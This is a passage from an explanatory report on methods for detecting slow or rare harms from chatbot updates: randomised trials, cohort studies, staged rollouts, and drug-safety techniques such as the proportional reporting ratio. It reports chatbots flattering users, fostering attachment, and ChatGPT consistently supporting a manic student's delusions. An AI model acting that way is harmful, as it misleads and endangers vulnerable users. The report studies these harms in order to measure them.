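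2. Survey the participants, then randomly assign each of them to the old or the new version.
3. Keep both versions running unchanged for the whole trial. If either needs an urgent safety fix, apply it to both.
4. Survey everyone again at the same intervals, for example after two, four and twelve weeks, including people who have stopped using the chatbot.
5. Compare people according to the version they were assigned, whichever one they ended up using.

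The last step keeps the two groups comparable. If users who dislike the new version switch to a competitor, their later loneliness or relief is still an effect of receiving that version.

Existing users complicate the comparison because they may feel worse simply from losing a familiar version, as some GPT-4o users did. A developer could therefore randomise them separately from new users, who have no such loss. If only existing users get worse and they recover by the twelfth week, the switch to the new version is probably the cause. The new version itself is the more likely cause if new users get worse too.

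Missing answers limit what even a well-run trial can establish. Suppose a developer assigns 1,000 people to each version and 890 in each group complete the final survey, the same completion rate as in Kirk and colleagues' main trial. If 62 of the 890 in one group report that their mental health has got worse, the true number among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 62 to 172. The developer should also check whether more people failed to complete the survey in one group than in the other.

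### How many people the test needs

The number of people depends mostly on how small an effect the developer wants to detect. Let d be the difference between the average scores of the two groups, in standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people in each group is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

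| What the trial should detect | People needed per version |
|---|---|
| A difference of 0.2 standard deviations | About 400 |
| A difference of 0.1 | About 1,600 |
| A difference of 0.05 | About 6,300 |
| A rise from 1 to 2 serious events per 10,000 people | About 235,000 |

An effect as small as 0.05 standard deviations can matter on a large service. Suppose loneliness follows a bell curve and the loneliest 10% of users count as severely lonely. If an update makes everyone lonelier by that amount, the severely lonely share rises to about 10.9%. On a service with 100 million users, around 900,000 more people would be severely lonely.

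A developer could detect such an effect at modest cost. Paying 12,600 people for half an hour of surveys each, at the UK advice trial's rate of £18 an hour, would cost about £113,000. Adjusting for people's survey scores at the start of the trial would cut the number of people needed by about half if their first and last scores have a correlation of 0.7.

Testing many outcomes requires more people. If a developer checks 20 unrelated outcomes at the 5% level, it should expect one false alarm on average. Avoiding this requires a stricter threshold, and therefore a larger trial. Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group to have at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30, allowing for multiple tests. For a single outcome, the simple formula, adjusted for a 90% chance, gives about 234 per group.

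Rare events are the hardest to detect. In the last row of the table, the developer would expect only about 24 events among users of the old version and 47 among users of the new one, out of 470,000 participants in total. The trials described here are all far smaller.

Averages can also hide serious harm to a small group. If an update makes 1% of users worse off by one standard deviation and leaves everyone else unchanged, the average changes by only 0.01 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 157,000 people per version. If a short questionnaire could identify a group in which 10% of people would be harmed this much, about 1,600 people per version from that group would be enough, but the trial would then deliberately recruit the people most likely to be harmed.

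A result of "no significant difference" should not be enough to approve an update. With 400 people per version and no adjustment for starting scores, the 95% interval extends about 0.14 standard deviations either side of the estimate, so a trial that found no difference would still be compatible with a worsening of 0.14. The developer should approve the update only if the interval rules out any worsening larger than it has decided to tolerate. This rule encourages large trials because they give narrower intervals, whereas blocking only significant harm would encourage trials too small to detect it.

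### Keeping people on a version that may be worse

A trial lasting several weeks leaves some participants on a version that may be harming them. In medicine, the usual justification for random assignment is that experts don't yet know which treatment is better. This seems a reasonable standard for chatbots too. It would not have justified keeping users on the April 2025 GPT-4o update for a month to measure the damage, after the weekend on which staff saw what was wrong. A trial is easier to justify for an update that looks at least as good as the old version but could have slow effects that nobody has measured.

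A randomised trial exposes far fewer people to an untested update than releasing it to everyone does, and without a control group the company may never learn that the update harmed them. Companies also already assign users to versions by chance in ordinary A/B tests. The objection that a company should not experiment on its users' well-being at all is stronger when the company suspects a particular harm and could avoid it by changing the model. It should then make the change, or study the harm in a way that exposes fewer people.

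The research trials show some ways to protect participants. Kirk and colleagues had ethics committee approval, obtained informed consent and monitored participants throughout. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues noticed the chatbot making conversations unnecessarily emotional, and changed its instructions before the main trial. Mindsurf uses a separate AI system to look for signs of acute distress so that someone can follow up. Angelucci and colleagues gave the control group access to the app after six months, so nobody permanently missed out on a treatment that turned out to work.

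A developer can also assign fewer people to the version it is less sure of. To detect a difference of 0.2 with equal groups, it needs about 785 people, 393 of them on the new version. If it assigns only 10% of participants to the new version, it needs about 2,180 people, but only 218 of them use that version. A company with millions of users can easily enrol the larger total, and the unequal split exposes 44% fewer people to the new version.

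Independent monitors should be able to stop the trial early if one group is clearly doing worse. They need to set the stopping rules in advance, because repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If they check the results five times and stop whenever a difference reaches the usual 5% level, they will wrongly stop about 14% of trials in which the two versions are equally good. A stricter threshold for the early checks avoids this. But for severe harms such as suicide attempts, monitors might reasonably accept more false alarms, since delaying a harmless update usually does much less damage than continuing a harmful trial.

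Ending a trial can also be painful for participants. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 44% of participants used their own time to say goodbye to the chatbot, and they reported much more sadness about conversations ending than the others. A developer that withdraws a warm version after three months should warn its users beforehand and check on those who seem most attached.

### When updates arrive before the results

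GPT-4o had five major updates in its first year, or about one every ten weeks. A four-week trial could just fit between two updates if recruitment and analysis were quick. By the end of a six-month trial like Angelucci and colleagues', users would have moved on two or more versions. Publication adds further delay. Cachia and colleagues' 2026 paper uses data collected in autumn 2024.

A developer could delay the wide release of an update until the first few weeks of trial results are in. This would catch effects that appear within a month, but it would slow the developer down in a competitive market and hold back improvements as well as regressions. The developer might delay only updates that change how a chatbot relates to people, such as its warmth, its memory or its willingness to disagree, and release others, such as a fix for broken tables, immediately.

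Researchers can also test the effects of a behaviour instead of a particular model version. Kirk and colleagues measured the effects of different degrees of relationship-seeking, so a developer could grade a new model for this trait and use their results to predict its effects on users. They graded 100 existing models in a similar way. On their scale, where 0 is the unaltered Llama model and 1 is the most relationship-seeking version, the median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28. People became most attached at 0.5, so a further increase in relationship-seeking could be expected to increase attachment. Such predictions are uncertain because a new model will differ from Llama in many other ways. Trials also can't measure the effects of a harmful behaviour that no one has thought to vary.

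A third option is to keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on an old version for a year while everyone else receives each update. This would reveal a gradual decline that separate tests could miss. Suppose each of five updates lowers well-being by 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting the effect of any one of them would take about 39,000 people per version. Together they lower well-being by 0.1 standard deviations, which could be detected with about 1,600 people per group by comparing the first version with the last. The developer would learn that the updates had lowered well-being but not which ones were responsible.

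The people left on the old version would also miss a year of improvements, including more accurate medical answers and better responses to users in crisis. The developer could choose volunteers who understand this and can leave the old version at any time, but they might not be typical users. The developer would still have to give them every urgent safety fix, and each fix would make the old version less useful as a record of how the chatbot used to behave.

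## Surveys and logs that follow the same users for months

Researchers can also look for slow effects with a *cohort study*, which follows the same chatbot users over time without assigning them to conditions. It shows ordinary use and can run for as long as people keep answering. But people who use a chatbot in different ways usually differ in other respects too, so it is harder to tell what caused a change.

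Studying conversations one at a time can't replace following the same users for months. In 2025 Anthropic found that people who brought emotional problems to Claude often sounded more positive as the conversation went on. But Miles McCain, one of its researchers, said in Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) that the company could not claim these shifts were lasting benefits.

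### Claude users in March and September

In March 2026 Anthropic surveyed 2,192 Claude users about their life satisfaction, relationships, self-knowledge and capabilities, and in September 624 of them answered again. Anthropic compared their answers with records of how much they used Claude. Its *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) concludes that people's approach to AI tended to be more closely linked to their well-being than how much they used Claude.

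The Turkish news outlet Anews reports that well-being was almost unrelated to how much time people spent with Claude, how many conversations they had or how long they had been users. People tended to report better lives if they felt in control of their AI use and worse lives if they felt resigned to it. HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* reports that even the heaviest 1% of users showed no sign of lower well-being. If that means 1% of the participants, it is only about 22 people, too few to reveal anything but a large difference in well-being.

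Chatbot use can affect well-being even when the two are only weakly linked. For example, people with satisfying jobs might use Claude more, while heavy use makes everyone slightly lonelier, and the two effects could cancel out. An experiment can separate them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. The two-week group became less lonely relative to the one-day group, although most participants used AI mainly for productivity. The evidence is modest (p = 0.03), but the difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI.

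In Anthropic's survey, the average capability score fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5 among the 624 people who answered twice. The other three measures did not change significantly. Among those aged 18 to 24, the capability score fell by 0.27, equivalent to about one in four people rating themselves a full point lower. Agreement fell most for a statement about gaining new skills and knowledge. Anthropic found no evidence that changes in Claude use explained the decline. If anything, people who increased their use felt slightly more capable, though that link was not significant under the study's broadest statistical correction. Many young people start a course or a job in September, which may have affected how capable they felt.

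Self-rated capability may also be a poor way to detect lost skills. In interviews, 25% of the youngest group said that a skill had got worse since they began using AI, compared with 7% of people aged 45 and over. Yet people who reported such a loss did not rate their capabilities lower. Anthropic's researchers suspect that many now count what they can do with AI's help as part of their own ability. An update that encouraged students to hand over more of their essays could therefore weaken their writing without changing their self-ratings. To detect this, a developer would have to test their writing without AI before the update and again some months later.

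### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) mainly ask whether turning to AI for companionship causes loneliness or the reverse. The two psychologists surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times in a year. According to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four.

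Folk and Dunn found that people who increased their use of chatbots for company later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later fall in connection.

Results like these come from a *lagged analysis*, which uses people's answers at one survey to predict their answers at the next. In its simplest form, it fits an equation such as

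later isolation = a × earlier isolation + b × earlier chatbot use + everything else

Including earlier isolation lets the analysis compare people who started out equally isolated. If b is positive, those who used chatbots more tended to be more isolated by the next survey. A second equation swaps chatbot use and isolation to check whether isolated people later use chatbots more.

The order of events rules out the simplest kind of reverse causation, because isolation that begins in May can't have caused chatbot use in January. But something else may have caused both. A man whose marriage is failing might start confiding in a chatbot in January and become much lonelier when he moves out in April. He might have been just as lonely without the chatbot.

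Unreliable answers can create a false effect as well. Suppose nobody's loneliness ever changes, but a single question measures it so roughly that answers at two surveys have a correlation of only 0.6. Suppose also that lonely people use chatbots more, so that use has a correlation of 0.2 with the answers at each survey. With every variable measured in standard deviations, the equation gives

b = (0.2 − 0.6 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.2²) ≈ 0.08

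If lonelier people tend to use chatbots more, then when two people give the same answer about loneliness in January, the heavier user is probably lonelier than that answer suggests and likely to report more loneliness in May. With 979 people, this difference would be statistically significant even if chatbots had made nobody lonelier. Comparing each person with their own average over several surveys largely avoids this mistake, but it doesn't remove the effect of events such as a failing marriage, which can make someone both lonelier and more likely to use a chatbot.

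Folk and Dunn think easy but shallow conversations with chatbots may be crowding out more rewarding ones with people. That fits what Zhao and colleagues found when people gave up AI, though those participants had mostly not been using it for company. The broader measure is more stable, so a year may have been too short for chatbot use to change it. Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory and caution against strong conclusions.

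### Emotional conversations among heavy ChatGPT users

Surveys depend on what people notice and admit about themselves. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) combined surveys with chat logs. Their OpenAI and MIT project also ran the four-week trial with 981 people. They focused the log analysis on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with ChatGPT, because they expected speech to encourage emotional use.

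A language model labelled more than three million conversations. It first checked each one for five broad themes: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem and possible dependence on the chatbot. If it found a theme, it checked for related details from a list of twenty, such as whether the user had expressed affection or the chatbot had used a pet name like "honey". The team kept the labels and did not read the conversations. The team tested the labels on only a small set of examples, and presents them as a description of general patterns, not a precise account of any one chat.

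To find heavy users, the team listed the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages on a given day, updated the list on a rolling basis, and kept following everyone who had ever been on it. The team then analysed three months of use by the roughly 6,000 who chatted mostly in English.

Signs of emotional use were highly concentrated in a small share of heavy users. Most of the labels appeared rarely or never in most heavy users' conversations, for example in less than 1% of them. They appeared regularly only among the top tenth of these users, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. Because these were all unusually heavy users, the equivalent share of all ChatGPT users must be much smaller.

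OpenAI points out that platform-wide averages may therefore hide any effect on these people, which is a good reason to follow them separately.

The team also fitted a straight line to each person's daily share of emotional conversations, using people with at least 14 days of activity. Most lines were flat or falling, but a small number rose. The team could not tell from the logs whether the model or something in those people's lives was responsible. The falls may partly reflect how people were selected. Someone who makes the top 1,000 has probably had an unusually talkative day, perhaps because of a crisis, and later days would look calmer even if ChatGPT had no effect.

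In November 2024, 1,743 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode and 2,333 randomly selected users of that mode answered a short pop-up survey on ChatGPT's website. The two groups gave similar answers, though heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to be distressed by changes to its voice or personality. Among roughly 400 people with both survey answers and enough English conversations, those who called ChatGPT a friend also triggered the broad labels more often, which suggests that the labels capture something real. But people answered only once, so the survey can't show whether they had grown more attached.

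### People who drop out or never take part

Only 28% of the people in Anthropic's first survey answered the second. The fall in capability was measured in the same 624 people both times, so it can't be due to a change in who answered, but it may not reflect what happened to the other 1,568. People who had cut down on Claude were more likely to drop out, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic*. Some may have cut down because Claude was bad for them, and others because they no longer needed it.

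Suppose 10% of the original participants, or 219 people, had become much worse off by September. If 10% of those 219 answered the second survey, compared with 30.5% of everyone else, only 22 of the 624 replies would come from them. Anthropic would then have measured the share as 3.5% instead of 10%.

Paying people doesn't guarantee that they stay in a study. OpenAI and MIT offered $100 for finishing their trial, but only 981 of the 2,539 people they recruited finished. A developer's logs can show, for example, whether people who dropped out stopped using the product suddenly or had been talking about a crisis.

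Self-selection skews the sample before the first survey. Anthropic's participants were paid volunteers. Heavy users and paying subscribers were over-represented, and people who had stopped using Claude by March were missing. OpenAI's survey appeared only on its website, so people who used ChatGPT entirely by phone never saw it, even though Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones. A developer can reduce this problem by inviting a random sample of new accounts.

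### When the model changes between surveys

Claude also flattered users less often in the second of Anthropic's two surveys. In the spring, 8% of women's conversations and 2.6% of men's included flattering replies. By September the figures were 1% and 0.5%, according to HuffPost Greece. New models may explain much of the drop, since Anthropic has reported less sycophancy with each generation, but users may also have discussed different topics.

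This offers another possible explanation for the fall in capability scores. If Claude stopped telling people that their work was brilliant, some may have formed a lower and more accurate opinion of it. The fall would then be a side effect of an improvement. If this is right, scores should have fallen most among the people whose chats lost the most flattery. Because everyone answered in March and September, simply comparing the averages can't separate the effect of a new model from the effect of the start of term.

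Anthropic plans a further study of young people that will include some who don't use Claude. If both groups feel less capable in September, the season or something else they share is a more likely explanation than Claude. If only the Claude users feel less capable, Anthropic would still have to work out whether Claude caused this and, if so, which version.

The developer should record which model answered each message and any changes to the system prompt or to features such as memory. Recording only the model a participant chose is not enough, because OpenAI, for example, sometimes switched models partway through emotional conversations. Researchers outside the companies can seldom get these records. Anthropic acknowledges that data on how people use AI is concentrated in a handful of labs. Linking the records to survey answers also requires the participants' consent.

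### Releasing an update to some users first

A developer can separate the effects of an update from those of the season by releasing it to different groups at different times and surveying all of them before and after each release. In an invented example, group A receives an update in September and group B receives it in November. The start of term lowers everyone's capability score by 0.09. The update lowers a user's score by 0.07 at the first survey after it arrives and by 0.12 two months later.

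| Average capability score | August | October | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, updated in September | 4.20 | 4.04 | 3.99 |
| Group B, updated in November | 4.20 | 4.11 | 4.04 |

From August to October, group A falls by 0.16 and group B by 0.09. Group B hasn't received the update yet, so its fall shows what would probably have happened anyway. The estimated effect of the update is the difference between the two changes:

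(4.04 − 4.20) − (4.11 − 4.20) = −0.07

If everyone had received the update in September, the developer would have seen a fall of 0.16 but could not have told how much of it the update caused.

The comparison from October to December is less useful. Group B falls by 0.07 when its update arrives, but group A falls by another 0.05 because the harm is still growing. Subtracting group A's change from group B's gives an effect of only −0.02. When a harm builds up slowly, people who already have the update are a bad control group, so the developer should withhold the update from a third group until after the December survey.

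This method assumes that the groups would have changed by the same amount without the update. That is plausible if the developer assigns users to groups at random, which makes the waiting period a short randomised trial. It is less plausible if the update goes first to paying customers, or to a country whose school year starts at a different time. Comparing people who choose the new model with people who stay on the old one is even less reliable, because people may switch because their work or mood has changed. If the developer can't randomise, several surveys before the release would at least show whether the groups had been changing in parallel.

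The developer can compare heavy users separately. If it selects them by the same rule in both groups before the release, any tendency for their use to fall after a busy day should affect both groups equally and cancel out.

Labels can be misleading when researchers compare versions of a chatbot. Many labels describe what the chatbot wrote, and Phang and colleagues caution that an engaging model may express more affection whatever the user does. If a chatbot starts using more pet names, researchers need the user's messages and survey answers to tell whether the user has changed too. A labelling model is also more likely to mislabel longer conversations. If it wrongly flags 1% of messages, it will flag about 10% of ten-message conversations and 18% of twenty-message ones, so an update that only made chats longer would appear to make them more emotional.

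The more people drop out, the more the developer needs to recruit. If first and last scores have a correlation of 0.7, the developer needs about 940 people per group to answer both surveys to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the two groups' changes. At Anthropic's follow-up rate, that means starting with about 3,300 people per group. If 89% answered again, as in Kirk and colleagues' main trial, about 1,060 would be enough, with far fewer missing people to worry about.

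## Drug-safety reporting as a model for chatbot harm

A study that follows a few thousand chatbot users will include few cases of any rare harm, and its researchers must decide beforehand what to ask about. Drug regulators have the same problem. About 4% of new drugs leave the market because of serious harms that earlier trials missed, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026). Regulators therefore keep looking for harm after a drug goes on sale, and chatbot developers could borrow some of their methods.

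### How regulators watch a drug after approval

The process often starts with an *adverse-event report*, which records a harm that followed the use of a product and doesn't require proof that the product caused it. A doctor whose patient develops liver failure two weeks after starting a new drug can report it even if she is unsure of the cause. Patients and manufacturers also send reports. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stores them using a standard medical vocabulary so analysts can count similar events together. In March 2026 the agency began merging its separate databases for drugs, vaccines and other products into one, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, according to CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS*.

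Analysts screen the database for harms that people report unusually often with a particular drug. If a harm stands out, researchers check it in health records, which also cover patients who took the drug and stayed well. They may also run a trial. Reports are cheap to collect and can reveal a harm that nobody thought to look for. However, Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported.

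### How Sentinel searches health records

Instead of waiting for reports, regulators can search existing records for harm at regular intervals, which is called *active surveillance*. The FDA set up a national system for this, called Sentinel, in 2008. By 2016 it covered 178 million health plan members (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018, *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*).

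Sentinel has no central store of patient records. Sentinel Initiative's *How Sentinel Works* describes a system of *distributed queries*:

1. Insurers and healthcare organisations convert their own records of diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions into a common format, and remove or mask details that directly identify patients.
2. The Sentinel Operations Center sends each of them the same analysis program.
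3. Each organisation runs the program on its own computers.
4. It sends back de-identified results, which the centre can combine.

Suppose the FDA wants to know how often patients on a new drug develop liver failure. One insurer finds 6 cases in 100,000 patient-years (a patient-year is one patient taking the drug for one year), another finds 4 in 50,000 and a third finds 5 in 100,000. Together they have 15 cases in 250,000 patient-years, or 6 per 100,000. No single insurer had enough cases for a reliable answer, but the FDA can compare the combined rate with the rate among similar patients on an older drug.

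### Why few doctors reported heart attacks after Vioxx

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in 1999. A trial published in 2000 found more heart attacks among people taking Vioxx than among those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Because nobody in the trial took a placebo, it was unclear whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. More than 80 million people had used Vioxx by September 2004, when Merck withdrew it following a placebo-controlled trial that showed an increased risk after 18 months of treatment.

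Adverse-event reports had given little warning about Vioxx. When Merck withdrew the drug, its head of research said that the worldwide reporting system had "not turned up anything that was of concern", according to Pink Sheet's *Limitations Of FDA's Adverse Event Reporting System Highlighted By Vioxx* (2004). Steven Galson, then a senior FDA official, said that heart disease is so common that picking out the cases a drug caused is "almost impossible".

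In *COX-2 Inhibitors*, an editorial in the New England Journal of Medicine, Drazen (2005) argues that reporting systems can detect an increase in rare events such as sudden liver failure, but are much worse at detecting an increase in common ones such as heart attacks, which can do far more damage to public health. Suppose a million people take a painkiller for a year, and it raises the number of liver failures from 1 to 21 and heart attacks from 10,000 to 12,000. The drug causes 100 times as many heart attacks as liver failures. But doctors will look for a cause when a healthy patient has liver failure, and may not think of the painkiller when a 70-year-old has a heart attack.

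Health records might have revealed the danger of Vioxx much sooner than side-effect reports did. Patadia and colleagues searched databases covering about 30 million people in four European countries. In those records, patients taking Vioxx were having heart attacks at 4.5 times the usual rate by the third quarter of 2000. In the World Health Organization's database of reports, the link between Vioxx and heart attacks did not pass the usual threshold for flagging a risk until the last quarter of 2004, after the drug's withdrawal.

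The four-year gap is probably an overestimate. The method used on the health records did not correct for other differences between patients, and people with arthritis severe enough to need Vioxx may already have had a higher risk of heart attacks. Researchers at the time would also have waited six months to a year for the data. For the reporting database, Patadia and colleagues list only three specific search terms, such as "acute myocardial infarction", and not the plain term "myocardial infarction", so they may have missed some earlier reports.

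Moslemzadeh and colleagues found a similar but slower signal in British records, using two methods. The first compared each patient's use of Vioxx just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use in earlier months, and showed a clear link two years after the drug's launch. The second compared these patients with similar patients who had no such event, and showed a clear link after three years. Over the whole period, the estimated increase in risk was 83% with the first method and 18% with the second. The first estimate may be too high, because when use of a product is growing, people are more likely to be using it in the latest period whether or not it harms them. Researchers who used the first method to study chatbots would have the same problem.

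If doctors report chatbot harms the way they report drug harms, they are most likely to report those that are strange and obviously connected with a chatbot, such as the case of the man who replaced table salt with bromide. An update that made depression or divorce slightly more common could hurt many more people without any doctor reporting it.

### The proportional reporting ratio

Report counts alone don't show which product is more dangerous. *Musculoskeletal adverse events in dogs receiving bedinvetmab (Librela)*, a commentary on a veterinary drug, points out that paracetamol had 727 reports of human side effects in 2024 and the painkiller meloxicam had 10. Paracetamol probably had more reports because far more people take it.

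Analysts partly avoid this problem by comparing the mix of complaints about each product. The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) is the share of a product's reports that concern a particular harm, divided by the corresponding share for other products. Suppose a developer has received 1,400 adverse-event reports about its chatbot.

| | Reports of delusions | Other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
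| Version A | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| All other versions | 60 | 1,140 | 1,200 |

Delusions account for 15% of the reports about version A and 5% of the reports about the others, so

PRR = (30 / 200) / (60 / 1,200) = 15% / 5% = 3

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.0 to 4.5. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* gives a common test for whether such a ratio deserves attention. The test requires at least three reports of the harm, a PRR of at least 2, a confidence interval entirely above 1, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce. Here it is about 28, so version A easily meets the test. The developer has a *signal*, which is a reason to investigate.

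### Why a ratio of 3 does not mean three times the risk

To calculate a risk, the developer needs to know how many people used each version, including those who came to no harm. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* makes this point about drug reports, which contain no information on people who took the drug and had no health problem. Without the total number of users, 90 reports of delusions could reflect either a high or a low risk.

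| Users of version A | Users of other versions | Delusion reports per million users of A | Delusion reports per million users of others | Ratio of these rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12 million | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| 10 million | 10 million | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |

In the second case, users of version A report delusions half as often as other users, although the PRR is still 3. A developer can calculate these rates because it knows how many people use each version, whereas drug regulators often cannot calculate them from reports alone. But if users of one version are more likely to report a harm, that version will have a higher reporting rate even if the harm is no more common.

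The PRR also changes when people complain more or less about other things, even if the number of people with delusions stays the same. If the developer fixes a billing fault and version A receives 100 fewer reports about other problems, delusions make up 30 of 100 reports and the PRR doubles to 6. If an outage instead adds 400 complaints about version A, delusions make up 30 of 600 reports and the PRR falls to 1.

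Another problem is that the PRR compares versions only with one another, so the ratio is 1 if every version encourages delusions equally. OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 had a similar weakness.

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* warns that these ratios correlate only weakly to moderately with risks measured in proper studies, even for side effects where the match should be best. Researchers still often misread them. In *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues (2024) say that misreading them causes unjustified alarm and buries real signals in noise.

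### How publicity changes the reports

After Merck withdrew Vioxx, reports of heart attacks rose sharply. Patadia and colleagues found that 2,260 of the 2,422 heart attacks in the World Health Organization's database (93%) happened before the withdrawal but entered the database after it. The statistic measuring the strength of the link between the drug and heart attacks rose from 2.9 in late 2004 to 48.3 in 2006, when nobody was taking the drug any more. They suggest that the official warning encouraged doctors to report, and that lawyers may have prompted patients to do so.

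In the invented example, suppose a newspaper links version A to delusions, and 60 of its former users then report delusions they had months earlier. Delusions now make up 90 of 260 reports, or about 35%, and the PRR rises from 3 to 6.9. The new reports may all be true, but they don't show that version A has become more harmful.

The lawsuits over GPT-4o have probably had a similar effect on what people notice and report. An analyst should record when each harm happened as well as when it was reported, and calculate the ratio separately for reports made before the first major news coverage. Publicity affects health records less when staff record an event routinely, as hospitals do with heart attacks. But hospitals don't routinely record chatbot use, so publicity can also affect which patients' records mention it.

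### Psychiatric records in Denmark

The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and two colleagues examined the records of 53,974 patients who had used one Danish region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched more than ten million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes and agreed that those on 38 patients were compatible with a harmful effect on mental health.

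Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). Some patients had used a chatbot to count calories or look for suicide methods. The researchers could not publish exact numbers for categories with fewer than five patients, because someone might recognise those patients. They also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their illness or easing loneliness.

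The 38 cases are 0.07% of the patients, but this is a poor estimate of how common the harm is, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only Claude or Gemini. The notes also don't show whether the chatbot caused the harm, since mania itself can keep someone talking to ChatGPT all night.

Aarhus University's *New research* reports that the number of notes describing possible harm rose over time. According to NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026), Østergaard thinks greater awareness among staff probably explains part of the rise. Suppose chatbots harm 200 patients in each of two years. If staff ask 5% of these patients about chatbots in the first year and 15% in the second, and every patient asked says yes, the records will show 10 cases and then 30.

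### A similar search in Tennessee

In a later and larger American study, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center from December 2022 to April 2026. Among patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, they found 28 whose psychosis had apparently worsened through chatbot use, 28 who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 who had used a chatbot without apparent harm.

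Seventeen of the 28 harmed patients (61%) were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 who had used chatbots harmlessly. People in the early stages of psychosis may be especially vulnerable to chatbots. But doctors may also ask new patients more questions, and so be more likely to hear about a chatbot. The team judged that chatbots had worsened existing symptoms in 18 cases and set off new symptoms in previously healthy people in only 3.

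The team notes that 24 of the 28 cases came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. This is weak evidence against the model, because those months made up 57% of the study period, so about 16 cases would have fallen in them at a constant rate, and chatbot use was growing rapidly. ChatGPT appears by name in the records of only 15 cases. By the end of the period, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o as the default and then retired it, so some of the later patients may never have used it. Bergson and colleagues say their design cannot establish causation.

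They also suggest that their rate of 0.013% agrees with OpenAI's estimates, but the comparison means little because their figure is the share of psychiatric patients with a recorded case over more than three years. OpenAI's estimates are shares of users in one week and shares of messages.

Single case reports give more detail. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT intensively for his master's thesis and then for self-development, and over eight weeks he became manic. He believed he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the American tariffs of April 2025. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs. Seven months after leaving hospital, he had no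 symptoms and was working full time.

The tariffs help date the episode to spring 2025, but OpenAI changed GPT-4o more than once around then, so the date does not identify the version. Many other published cases are documented less thoroughly. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of the evidence, notes that most published cases include no structured psychiatric assessment or long-term follow-up, and that none has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

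### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

A developer can look for signs of crisis in conversations without waiting for anyone to reach a hospital. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) gives three estimates.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Users per 100 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 70,000 | 0.01% |
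| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 150,000 | 0.05% (also counts less explicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 150,000 | 0.03% |

These groups overlap, so the figures can't be added together. The figures also describe only what people write, not what illnesses they have or whether ChatGPT made them worse. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will have some who are suicidal for reasons unrelated to it.

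OpenAI warns that small changes in measurement can greatly alter estimates of such rare events. Suppose 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else will flag 560 people correctly and 999 by mistake. The measured share will be 0.16%, more than twice the true share. If an improved detector halved the false alarms, the measured share would drop to 0.11%, and the developer might wrongly conclude that its update had helped.

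OpenAI expects its definitions to change and says future figures may not be comparable with these. To check an update for regressions, it would have to apply the same detector to conversations from both the old and new versions of the model. Its published estimates don't separate model versions, so outsiders can't use them to judge an update.

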